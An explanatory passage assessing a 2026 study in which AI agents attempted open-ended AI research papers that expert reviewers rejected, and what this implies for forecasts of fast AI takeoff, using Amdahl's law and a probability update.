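To improve itself without people, AI has to do AI research, including the parts where nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using the main questions from two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question and write its own paper, with $3,000 for using the model and more for running experiments. It could not look up the original findings because the papers were not yet public. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's work.

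The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did the engineering well. They read the earlier research, repaired faults in their computing systems and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

The agents lacked judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. They gave up their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. Another AI agent repeatedly reviewed their drafts and never recommended acceptance, but they added caveats instead of trying a different approach. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When the researchers repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it made nearly all the same mistakes.

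These results count against the idea that AI could already run a research programme alone, but the test covered only two questions. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the test, are well known for doubting a fast takeoff. Companies have released better models since July.

AI agents' engineering may also have improved quickly. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a research paper from start to finish. Three failed while the agents were building or evaluating their experiments. The agents in the July test got through those stages, but the two studies used different systems and tasks, so they do not measure a trend. The agents' judgement might improve quickly as well. Kirgis and colleagues found that the AI reviews identified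 many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. If such reviews are reliable, developers could use them to train agents to do better research. Nobody knows whether they are, because the AI reviewers saw no good papers and so were not tested on recognising one.

It is also unclear how much AI progress needs this kind of judgement. AI is already good at tasks with a measurable goal, such as making a model run faster. Suppose such tasks make up half of the work in AI research, and AI makes them 100 times faster. Research as a whole then goes less than twice as fast, because people still do the other half at the old speed. If AI can speed up 90% of the work by the same factor, research goes about nine times as fast. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. A forecast of takeoff therefore depends heavily on the share of research that AI cannot yet speed up, which Kirgis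 and colleagues say they do not know.

The failed papers should lower a minister's estimate of the probability of a fast takeoff, but probably not by much. The AI Futures Project's forecast allows up to ten years for self-improvement to begin, so it is compatible with agents failing in mid-2026. Suppose the agents had an 80% chance of failing if a fast takeoff is coming and were certain to fail if it isn't. Their failure would lower the minister's estimate from 10% to about 8%, which is still above the 6% at which the ranking reverses. Repeated failures by much stronger models would be better evidence that a fast takeoff is unlikely.
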